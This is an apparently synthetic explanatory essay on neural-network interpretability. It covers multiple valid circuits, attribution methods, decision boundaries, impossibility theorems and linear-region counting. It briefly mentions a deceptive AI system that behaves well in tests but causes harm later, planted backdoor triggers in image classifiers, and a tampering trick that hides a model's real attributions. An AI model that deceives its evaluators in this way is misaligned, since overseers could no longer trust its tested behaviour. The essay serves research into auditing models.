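That may not always be possible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a model might rely on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. They conjecture that people can understand most or all of what matters in such models, and argue that the field can succeed only if this is true, but they leave the case for it to future work. Karimi also sees a practical limit, because people cannot follow billions of components one by one, and concludes that researchers must group them into larger units.

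### Whether there is a mechanism to find

If Dong and colleagues are right to doubt that a piecewise linear network has an intrinsic mechanism, researchers who hold the mechanistic view have nothing to look for in one. Such a network might be just an enormous collection of linear formulas, with no overall method behind them.

Some networks may be collections of unrelated formulas, but piecewise linearity does not show it. The Pizza algorithm comes from a network that, as Zhong and colleagues point out, amounts to a plain ReLU network. When they restricted it to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Listing the network's linear regions would not have revealed the circle or the midpoint. Finding that a network was a collection of unrelated formulas would also be a discovery about its mechanism, and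 it would matter to an auditor deciding how much to test.

### Too many mechanisms

A more serious objection is that several mechanistic accounts can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for each input whether it alone is 1.

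In one search, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR correctly with everything else removed. They then listed every way of reading each circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activity. This gave 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit. In another search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the algorithms' steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from a different input and checked whether the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

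The 85 circuits are less troubling than they sound, because Méloux and colleagues accepted any circuit whose outputs were right. That is itself a behavioural test, and a network with spare neurons will contain many parts that pass it. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because they held up under interventions on the network's internals. The median number of circuit readings also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

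Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Researchers match an algorithm to a network using a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activity. If the map can be any function, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. A match is informative only if the researcher restricts the map, for instance to linear functions, and that requires an assumption about how networks store information.

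Large language models raise similar problems. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activity with their activity on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Someone who found only one of them might wrongly conclude that it alone was responsible. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

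Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare word-pieces. The circuits contained different connections, but circuits found with rare word-pieces also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable. It also considers companies that file such explanations as evidence instead of publishing them as research. An auditor who receives one circuit would need to know how many others the company could have defended equally well.

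Explanations of the internal mechanism can also be incomplete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers may correctly identify one component that retrieves a fact but miss others that contribute to the same answer. Most current methods explain the choice of a single word-piece, and behaviour over a long text remains difficult to explain.

A network still has a definite mechanism, and the full record of its calculations on an input is unique, but there can be more than one simplified account that a person could use. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people might accept several such accounts as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or helps to control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. People who accept several accounts on these grounds are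 judging explanations by their usefulness, so they can no longer reject a boundary or an attribution just because it leaves out the mechanism.

### Casper's engineering test

In *EIS II*, an essay in a series on interpretability for engineers, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argues that the term "interpretability" is not fundamentally important to an engineer. He sees finding a circuit, measuring accuracy, constructing an input that fools the model and noticing a bias in the training data as ways of learning about a model, and thinks engineers should judge them all by their usefulness.

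Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real incident in 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice studies the network's neurons and publishes five kinds of evidence for a detailed hypothesis. When another researcher edits the network based on her hypothesis, it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains few Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem. Because the story is invented, it shows that mechanistic work can be less effective than a simpler approach, but not that it usually is. A reader commented that Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop the classifier from labelling anything as a gorilla.

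Some safety researchers believe that mechanistic work deserves special treatment because it could expose a deceptive system that behaves well in tests but would cause harm later. This resembles the auditor's worry about a single altered entry in the lender's table. Casper takes the danger seriously but replies that AI can do great harm without deception, and that other methods could also help detect deception.

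Attribution methods do badly by Casper's standard. Casper and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers so that adding a small pattern to a picture would trigger a wrong label. They then tested whether 16 attribution methods highlighted the pattern, measuring how far each method's map was from a correct one. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but all except one almost always did worse than a blank map. Casper acknowledges that a map can be useful without marking the whole pattern, but a map that highlighted only one correct pixel would have done better than the blank one.

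Casper's deeper objection is that attributions describe only the inputs someone has already chosen to examine, so they give little help in predicting what a model will do with very different ones. An engineer might learn as much by looking through test cases for patterns in the model's answers. Attributions showed that the classifier of Christian and atheist posts relied on the word "Posting", but counting how often each word appeared in the two groups would have shown this too. Casper knew of no study that compared attributions with examining examples. He knew of only one in which attributions taught people something truly new about a model. In that study, scores for individual words helped people write text that fooled a language classifier, though it took them a lot of work.

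## Whether an attribution tells you where the boundary lies

With the lender's formula, the gradient and the boundary give nearly the same information. The gradient of the score is (2, −1). The boundary, 2·income − debt = 4, runs in the direction (1, 2), because debt can rise by 2 for every 1 that income rises. The gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, since 2·1 − 1·2 = 0, and is therefore called the boundary normal. For the refused applicant, who has an income of 3 and a debt of 4, it gives the direction of the shortest route to approval.

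Someone who knows that the classifier is linear can draw the line from this one applicant's score and gradient. The score is −2 and the gradient has length √5, so the line is 2/√5, or about 0.9, away from the applicant in the direction of the gradient. SHAP and Integrated Gradients also work if one knows the baseline. Relative to the average applicant, both methods attributed −2 to income and −2 to debt. The refused applicant earns 1 less than average and owes 2 more, so dividing the attributions by these differences, −1 and 2, gives the weights, 2 and −1.

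In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) call the boundary's normal vector the only vector that faithfully explains a linear classifier's labels. Other directions can also raise the score, such as (0, −1), which corresponds to paying off debt, but a reader given that direction as the explanation would conclude that income makes no difference.

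### Networks made of flat pieces

In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input comes from the linear formula for the region that contains the input, and the decision boundary may not pass through that region. If it doesn't, as Wang and colleagues explain, the gradient is normal to the boundary the network would have if that formula applied everywhere.

Suppose the lender revises its formula. Reducing debt below 3.5 no longer improves the score, and income above 3.5 has a weight of 10 instead of 2:

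s = 2·income + 8·max(0, income − 3.5) − max(debt, 3.5) − 4.

A very small ReLU network could calculate this. The refused applicant still scores −2 and the gradient is still (2, −1), but no segment of the new boundary is perpendicular to that gradient. The boundary is a vertical line at an income of 3.55 for debts up to 3.5, and the steep line 10·income − debt = 32 for larger debts.

An applicant who relied on the gradient would expect to reach the boundary by paying the debt down to 2, but paying off all of it would only raise the score to −1.5. The applicant would also expect to need an income of 4, when 3.6 is enough. The nearest boundary point has an income of about 3.59 and a debt of about 3.94, and the normal there is (10, −1).

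Wang and colleagues see evidence that this happens often in real networks. People who try to fool image classifiers with tiny alterations usually do better taking many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time, than taking one large step. Recalculating would not help much if the first gradient already pointed to the nearest boundary.

They also prove a limit on the error. Let g(x) be the gradient at the input x, let x′ be the nearest point on the boundary, and let n be the normal there. Then

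‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ · ‖x − x′‖,

where λ limits how much the gradient can change per unit of distance from x. This follows almost directly from the definition of λ, so the bound is only as useful as λ is small. In the revised formula, the gradient jumps by 8 at a distance of 0.5, so λ is at least 16. The bound then allows an error of about 9.5, more than four times the length of the gradient itself.

Wang and colleagues expect λ to be smaller in robust models, which give the same label when the input changes slightly. Engineers usually produce such models by adversarial training, which uses images altered to make the network misclassify them. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) brings it closer to the boundary normal.

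### Taking the gradient at the boundary

For other networks, Wang and colleagues propose two methods that start from the decision boundary. Their Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) finds the nearest input with a different label and takes the gradient there. Their Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) uses that input as the baseline for Integrated Gradients, much as Morasso and colleagues later recommended. For the lender's revised score, BSM gives (10, −1), and BIG attributes −1.94 to income and −0.06 to debt. Both correctly show that raising income is the quick way to approval.

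Finding the exact nearest boundary point in a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Wang and colleagues therefore run several attacks that alter an input to fool the classifier, and keep the closest altered input any of them finds. *MFABA* (2023) presents a later boundary-based method that aims to be faster, and credits BIG as one of the first methods to use such attacks to locate boundaries for explanation.

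Wang and colleagues tested their account on 1,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, using ordinary and robust versions of ResNet50, a deep network for images. The plain gradient differed from BSM by an average of 8.48 in the ordinary network and 0.41 in the most closely aligned robust one. In two other robust networks, the differences were 2.25 and 1.61. For Integrated Gradients and BIG, the difference fell from 17.07 to 0.69.

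These figures fit the theory, but they measure the distance between two vectors, not the angle between them. Adversarial training plausibly makes all gradients shorter, because a shorter gradient makes a label harder to change. In that case, the distance would shrink even if the directions were no closer. The average angle would have been a better measure.

A second experiment tested whether the attributions fell inside a box people had drawn around the object in each photograph. Higher scores are better on all three measures below.

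| Method | Overlap with box (ordinary / robust) | Share of attribution inside box (ordinary / robust) | Share of attributions in box that are positive (ordinary / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

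BIG did best of these four, although SmoothGrad scored 0.55 on the second measure for the ordinary network. BSM, the method that most directly describes what happens at the nearest boundary, scored the same as the plain gradient. This is unsurprising in the robust network, where the two are nearly the same vector, but in the ordinary network they differ considerably and BSM still did no better. Wang and colleagues conclude that a single boundary segment is not enough and that BIG does better because it combines several.

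BIG's large lead on the third measure has a simpler explanation. In a linear classifier, the line from the nearest boundary point to the input runs in the direction of the weights, so each pixel's difference from the baseline is proportional to its weight. Multiplying the difference by the weight gives a value proportional to the weight squared, which is never negative. Nearly every pixel would therefore count in favour of the predicted label, whether or not it was part of the object. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that BIG's choice of baseline may account for some of its advantage here.

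Scoring attributions by boxes also assumes that the network should use the object itself. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a correct attribution would highlight the water and get a low score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many boxes are too large or miss relevant objects, but even perfect boxes would only show where the object is, not what the network uses.

### One boundary, different attributions

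Two classifiers can have the same boundary and very different attributions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes each logit's gradient but not the probabilities or labels, which depend only on the differences between logits.

For the lender's original formula, let the logit for approval be s and the logit for refusal be 0. Now add 5·debt to both:

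approval: 2·income + 4·debt − 4

refusal: 5·debt

The difference is still 2·income − debt − 4, so every applicant gets the same decision and the same probability of approval as before. But the gradient of the approval logit is now (2, 4), as if more debt made approval more likely. With the average applicant as the baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes −2 to the refused applicant's income and +8 to their debt.

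The +8 correctly describes the approval logit, which rises with debt. But explaining that logit alone is a mistake, because the decision also depends on the refusal logit. The refusal logit rises by 10 over the same distance, so debt still hurts the applicant.

In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) carried out this manipulation on VGG19, a standard image classifier. They multiplied the activity at the top-left position of a late layer by 10 and added the result to every logit, which left the network's outputs unchanged. GradCAM maps of single logits had highlighted a football or a dog, but after the change they highlighted the top-left corner of the picture. Maps calculated from the probabilities did not change.

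The alteration does not affect the network's errors, so further training would not remove it. Lerma and Lucas warn that someone could upload an altered network to a public repository and few people would notice. They add that something similar could conceivably happen by accident, since training does not penalize it.

The repair is to explain a difference between logits, or a probability. For the lender, the difference between the two gradients is (2, 4) − (0, 5) = (2, −1), the boundary normal again. With two classes, the gradient of the probability points in the same direction. With more classes, the gradient of the logarithm of a class's probability is

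∇log pᵢ = ∇zᵢ − (p₁∇z₁ + … + pₙ∇zₙ),

which compares the class's logit with an average of all the logits, weighted by their probabilities. Anything added to every logit cancels out. To find the normal of the boundary between two particular classes, one needs the difference between those two logits, at a point where they tie.

Wang and colleagues' methods need this repair too, because BSM uses only the logit of the predicted class. The lender's predicted class for this applicant is refusal, whose logit is originally 0 for everyone, so BSM would give (0, 0). After adding 5·debt, it would give (0, 5). Neither is perpendicular to the line. Single logits remain common in practice. One of the two sample reports that Sarpong and Commey give with their checklist explains the logit of an image classifier's predicted class. A report could therefore follow the checklist and still present a map that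 someone could change without altering any prediction.

If single logits can have almost any gradient, it is puzzling that their maps so often highlight the right object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logits also reflect how typical an image is of its class, although the softmax does not require this. They tested the idea by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with an added objective that pushed the logits towards describing the images themselves. The gradient maps became clearer and more explanatory, but accuracy fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. If they are right, a map may highlight a dog's face because the picture is typical of dogs, even if the face does not help distinguish "dog" from the closest rival class.

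### What the repair does not fix

Explaining the difference between logits removes only changes that affect no probability, and the same boundary can go with different probabilities. Suppose a lender multiplies the original score by e^(−debt), which is always positive. The new score has the same sign as the old one for every applicant, so the boundary and all decisions are the same. For the refused applicant, the new gradient is

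e⁻⁴ · (2, 1), or about (0.037, 0.018).

More debt now raises the probability of approval towards one half, but never past it. An applicant who borrowed more on this advice would still be refused, but with less confidence. On the boundary itself, where the original score is zero, the gradient still points in the direction (2, −1). This is a good argument for Wang and colleagues' idea of going to the boundary first, as long as one uses the difference between logits there.

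Recording the inputs differently can also change an attribution. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) compares two networks that classify handwritten digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. The constants in the second network's first layer cancel the shift, so both networks have the same weights and give the same answer for every image. Their gradients are also identical, but Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline produces different maps. The paper proposes that attribution methods should satisfy "input invariance", which rules out such differences.

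The lender could cause the same problem by recording each applicant's income and debt as differences from the average. A baseline of zero would then mean the average applicant, and the attributions would change from +6 and −4 to −2 and −2, as in the earlier comparison of baselines.

On this view, the failure comes mostly from the analyst's choice of baseline. Zero meant a black pixel in the first network and a white one in the second, so the two maps measured each pixel's contribution against different images. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for both, the maps matched. They could still make the maps differ again by adding a pattern, such as a checkerboard, to every image instead of a constant. Shifting the baseline along with the data fixes the problem in general, but someone who sees only the finished map cannot tell whether the analyst did this.

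Two classifiers can have similar accuracy without having the same boundary. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (Amoroso, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers of brain scans that use two ways of measuring the distance between patients. On one set of MRI scans, they scored 0.825 and 0.826 at separating patients from healthy people, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers ranked parts of the brain differently, but they also disagreed about some individual patients, so the different rankings may reflect different boundaries.

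### One attribution, opposite behaviour

Conversely, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that models can have the same attribution and behave in opposite ways near the input. This is a worse problem for anyone who hopes to learn about a boundary from attributions. The theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including Integrated Gradients and the usual version of SHAP, which treats features as independent.

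The idea is easiest to see with one feature. There is nothing to divide, so completeness gives that feature the whole difference:

φ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

The slope of f at x does not appear in this formula. Suppose a lender considers only income, the applicant's income is 3, and the baseline is an income of 0. Here are two possible models:

- Model A starts at −4 for an income of 0 and rises steadily by ⅔ for each unit of income, reaching −2 at an income of 3.
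- Model B also starts at −4, rises to −1 at an income of 2, and then falls by 1 for each further unit, so it is also at −2 for an income of 3.

The attribution is −2 − (−4) = +2 in both cases. A higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. An applicant who knows only the +2 cannot tell which model the lender uses.

The attribution can also change while the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same. If model A gave a score of +1 for an income of 0 but kept its values for all incomes above 2, the attribution would fall from +2 to −3, and the applicant's prospects would not change.

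Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features by considering models that sum a separate function of each feature. Linearity requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model, so the case above applies to each feature separately. To build a model with a chosen attribution, they give it the desired behaviour in a small interval around x and extend it outside that interval with a straight line. They then adjust the line's slope until the model's average output over the baseline has the value they need.

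This requires only that the baseline include some values outside the small interval and that the class of possible models be rich enough to contain the constructed one. Neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition because ReLU networks can reproduce any such piecewise linear function.

The theorem treats the reader of an attribution as someone carrying out a statistical test. The reader has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the score rises with income here" and "the score falls". Specificity is the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit each hypothesis. The theorem is that

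specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

for every rule the reader could apply to the attribution. Someone who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would have 0.5 for both, which is already as good as this limit allows.

An attribution of zero therefore doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a study of clinical trials, which concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival. Even finding zero attributions in many cases doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes a function that depends on two features, yet the SHAP value for one of them is zero everywhere there is data. The data forms a ring, but SHAP also evaluates the function at combinations of features outside the ring, where the function's values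 are chosen to make that feature's SHAP values zero.

### Experiments on recourse and spurious features

A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three were images. For 20 test inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed.

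They then asked whether attributions could predict these changes in two tasks. The first was recourse, finding a change that would improve someone's outcome. The attribution had to show whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The second was detecting spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. For this, the attribution had to show whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

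SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though they also failed in many cases. Their successes probably came from the fact that both tasks concern small changes to the input, and these methods use only the model's behaviour near the input. On images, every method was close to random guessing.

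The image results have little bearing on how people use heat maps, because the experiment changed one pixel at a time. Few people look at a heat map to find out what would happen if a single pixel became slightly brighter. A test that changed whole patches would be closer to normal use.

A more important weakness of the recourse results is that they test a rule that can fail even for a linear model. Bilodeau and colleagues predicted that raising a feature would help if its attribution was above some threshold. The original lender's refused applicant earns less than average, so their income has an attribution of −2 relative to the average applicant, yet earning more would help. If applicants are spread evenly around the average, the sign of an attribution would correctly show whether raising the feature helps only about half the time. Dividing the attribution by the applicant's difference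 from the average would give the correct weight every time.

This probably also explains why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with each feature's average as the baseline than with its minimum. No input is below the minimum, so with that baseline the attribution's sign is always right for a linear model. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, which Bilodeau and colleagues took from published applications, but weaker evidence that the attributions contained no useful information. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it applies to every rule, including division by the difference.

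### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is a worst-case result. It requires only one pair of models that behave differently but have the same attribution, and training may rarely produce such models. Someone who knew that lenders' scores always rise with income could rule out model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues reply that such pairs are not rare, since infinitely many models would serve. They also calculate how often the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in a simple family of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. At x = 1, this happens between a quarter and half of the time. For example, if a = 1, n = 2, and the baseline has an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6, the slope at 1 is +1 but the attribution is −0.6. The proof assumes that the baseline averages zero, but the printed result omits this condition, and without it the two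 signs can agree almost always. The result shows that the problem isn't confined to elaborate constructions, but networks aren't trained by drawing a from a bell curve.

Another reply is that the limits disappear for simple models. In a linear model, every complete and linear attribution reveals the weight of any feature that differs from its baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this to models that are nearly linear. They consider complete and linear methods that give zero to features the model ignores and that change only gradually as the model's outputs change. For smooth models with features between 0 and 1, any such attribution equals the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder no larger than

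½ · L · d · M,

where d is the number of features, M is the greatest curvature of the model, and L is how much the attribution can change when the model's outputs change. For a linear model M is zero, so the remainder disappears.

The bound helps most with tables that have few columns. A colour photograph may have 150,000 input values, so M would have to be tiny for the bound to be useful. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their corners. But as the smoothed network approaches the original, its curvature at the corners increases and the bound grows without limit.

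The theorem does not apply to gradients when the question is only about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any given model, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature within some sufficiently small distance. SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at every distance, however small, because they depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline. *VARSHAP* (2025) responds to this dependence on distant behaviour by proposing a local attribution based on variance.

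The changes for which a gradient is accurate can be too small to matter. Suppose the lender adds 0.01·sin(1000·debt) to the original score. No score changes by more than 0.01, so the boundary barely moves. But the slope for debt now swings between −11 and +9, and its sign can flip when debt changes by about 0.002, or 20 in ordinary money. The gradient would be correct for a change of a few coins, but it wouldn't help an applicant who is thinking about paying off 10,000.

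Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) generalize this point in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They start with all the models a person considers possible, given that person's prior knowledge and the prediction received. An explanation is informative if it rules out some of the predictions those models could make on a random sample of other inputs. By this standard, gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions in general, even with a known limit on the functions' slopes, but become informative if there is also a known limit on how quickly the slopes change. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative about trees with a known maximum depth.

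Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is still uninformative about these large classes, because changing a model on an arbitrarily small part of the input space is enough to make it match all of them. However, their definition is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty, while people usually reason about what is likely. A loan officer who has seen consistent attributions for 1,000 applicants has some reason to expect the same for the next, even though a strange model could have produced them all. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments from probability to future work. They accept attributions as rough guides for exploring data or finding bugs. In legal or medical settings, they recommend supplying information about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

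An applicant can use the lender's attributions to locate the boundary if they already know that the formula is linear. Otherwise, the same attributions are consistent with a boundary almost anywhere except at the applicant's own position.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on many altered inputs. If the refused applicant asks whether an extra 10,000 of income would be enough, the original lender can enter an income of 4 and see that the score is exactly zero. This requires no baseline, and the answer is correct even if the model is a deep network or a lookup table.

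This remedy measures the classifier's behaviour directly instead of inferring it from attributions. Checking which altered applications would succeed maps the boundary near one applicant, so people who equate interpretation with knowing the boundary could reasonably claim the method as their own. Like the direct tests that Krishnan favours, it works only once someone has a specific question. An attribution might still help them form that question by suggesting which features to test first.

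The number of runs that querying requires also grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and even a small picture of a shirt has 784 pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues consider just ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs. They ask whether changing the features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect a model that does this over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

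## Whether a high-dimensional boundary can be put in a form people can read

Running a model on altered applications reveals the boundary near one applicant. Someone who thinks the boundary is the interpretation needs all of it, in a form that a person can use. The original lender's boundary is a single line. The revised lender, whose score is

s = 2·income + 8·max(0, income − 3.5) − max(debt, 3.5) − 4,

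takes slightly more work. The formula changes where income passes 3.5 and where debt passes 3.5, so there are four linear regions.

| Income | Debt | Score in this region | Whom the lender approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3.5 | up to 3.5 | 2·income − 7.5 | nobody |
| up to 3.5 | above 3.5 | 2·income − debt − 4 | nobody |
| above 3.5 | up to 3.5 | 10·income − 35.5 | anyone with an income above 3.55 |
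| above 3.5 | above 3.5 | 10·income − debt − 32 | anyone whose income times 10 exceeds debt plus 32 |

The table can be shortened to one sentence: the lender approves an applicant if income is above 3.55 and 10·income − debt is above 32. This sentence is exact, and a loan officer could apply it with a calculator. Deriving it requires listing the linear regions, finding the ones that the boundary crosses and simplifying the result. These steps are much harder in larger networks.

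### Counting linear regions

The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes a network whose regions multiply with each layer. Its input is a single number between 0 and 1. The first layer has four neurons, which together turn a straight line into a zigzag with four slopes. A second layer of the same kind turns each slope into four, making 16, and L layers make 4^L. Ten layers have only 40 neurons but over a million regions.

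*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves a more general result. For n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n neurons each, where n is at least n₀, some choice of weights gives at least

⌊n/n₀⌋^(n₀(L−1)) · [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)]

regions. Here ⌊n/n₀⌋ is n/n₀ rounded down, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of n. With two inputs, such as income and debt, three layers of eight neurons can produce at least 16 · 16 · 37 = 9,472 regions. The same 24 neurons in a single layer would draw 24 lines across the chart, and 24 lines make at most 301 regions.

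Most networks probably have far fewer regions than that. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that before training, the average number of regions along any straight line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. The paper's experiments suggest that the number also stays far below the exponential maximum after training. However, a network can have few regions along any line and still have a huge number in total. A layer of 24 neurons divides any line into at most 25 pieces, but if the input has at least 24 features, as even a small picture does, the layer can divide the whole space into 2²⁴ regions, about 17 million.

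### One region at a time

A single region can be described exactly without the full list. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) presented a method for this, OpenBox, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. Like some others, they regard an interpretation of a network as the features that define its decision boundary.

OpenBox runs an input through the network and records which ReLU units are on and which are off (outputting zero). With this pattern fixed, the network only multiplies and adds, so it reduces to one linear formula per logit. OpenBox also writes down the inequalities that an input must satisfy to produce the same pattern. Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs that satisfy them form a single convex region, and the formulas are exact throughout it. The second row of the table shows the result for the refused applicant, who has an income of 3 and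 a debt of 4.

OpenBox describes a whole network by collecting the regions that contain training examples and adding others when new inputs fall in them. In a test network with two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, Chu and colleagues found 266 regions. They contrast this with the 2²², or about 4.2 million, conceivable on–off patterns, but that comparison makes 266 look smaller than it should, because a network of this shape can have at most 6,028 regions. The four neurons in the first layer can divide the plane of inputs into at most 11 regions, the 16 in the second can divide each of those into at most 137, and the two in the third can divide each of those into at most 4 (11 · 137 · 4 = 6,028).

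Chu and colleagues also looked at whether the formulas made sense. They trained a network with ten hidden neurons to tell ankle boots from bags, and pictures of its weights highlighted the ankle and heel. There was little to explain, because an ordinary linear classifier was right 99.7% of the time and the network 99.9%. Coats and pullovers were harder to tell apart. The network reached 86.8% and the linear classifier 83.9%, but the researchers called the network's weights "cluttered". Another network, whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero, reached 86.7%, and its weights highlighted the coat's collar and the pullover's shoulders. With these constraints, the number of regions fell from 23 to 18 for this task and from 78 to 3 for boots and bags. Engineers can therefore train a network to have a boundary that is easier to describe, at least on small tasks, although only the researchers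 judged how easy the pictures were to understand.

Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021) write in *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks* that the complete set of boundary pieces for a large image network is "too large to obtain". They instead take one flat surface from each of a sample of images, then choose a few surfaces that together enclose as many images with the same label as possible while excluding images with other labels. The explanation for one picture of a dog then also applies to many pictures of similar dogs.

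Lam and colleagues calculate each surface from the linear formula at one image and call it exactly a piece of the boundary, but it isn't always one. For example, the refused applicant's formula gives the line 2·income − debt = 4, and no part of that line belongs to the revised lender's boundary. People can't read the surfaces directly because they lie in a space of the network's internal features, so Lam and colleagues display them as heat maps. These heat maps are better chosen, but the reader still has to guess what about the highlighted area matters.

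### Why the nearest piece is hard to find

An applicant may care only about the nearest piece of the boundary. In a ReLU network this can be extremely hard to find, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, one has a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each network input be a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the condition above, the network calculates

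min(1, a + b + (1 − c)),

which is 1 if any of the three parts is true. For each input it also calculates |a − ½|, which is largest when a is exactly 0 or 1. ReLU units can do both calculations. If the network adds up all the results, the sum can reach its highest conceivable value only if the puzzle has a solution.

A program that could always tell whether some allowed change raises a network's score to a given threshold could therefore solve every such puzzle. That makes the problem NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a proof along these lines and credits it to Katz and colleagues.

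Even a rough estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary can be hard to compute. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) considers programs that guarantee a safe distance r, within which no change to the input alters the label. If the nearest boundary is at distance r₀, the ratio r₀/r should ideally be close to 1. The paper proves that unless P = NP, no fast program can always keep this ratio below roughly ln n for a network of n neurons, which is about 9 for 10,000 neurons. The proof measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the features.

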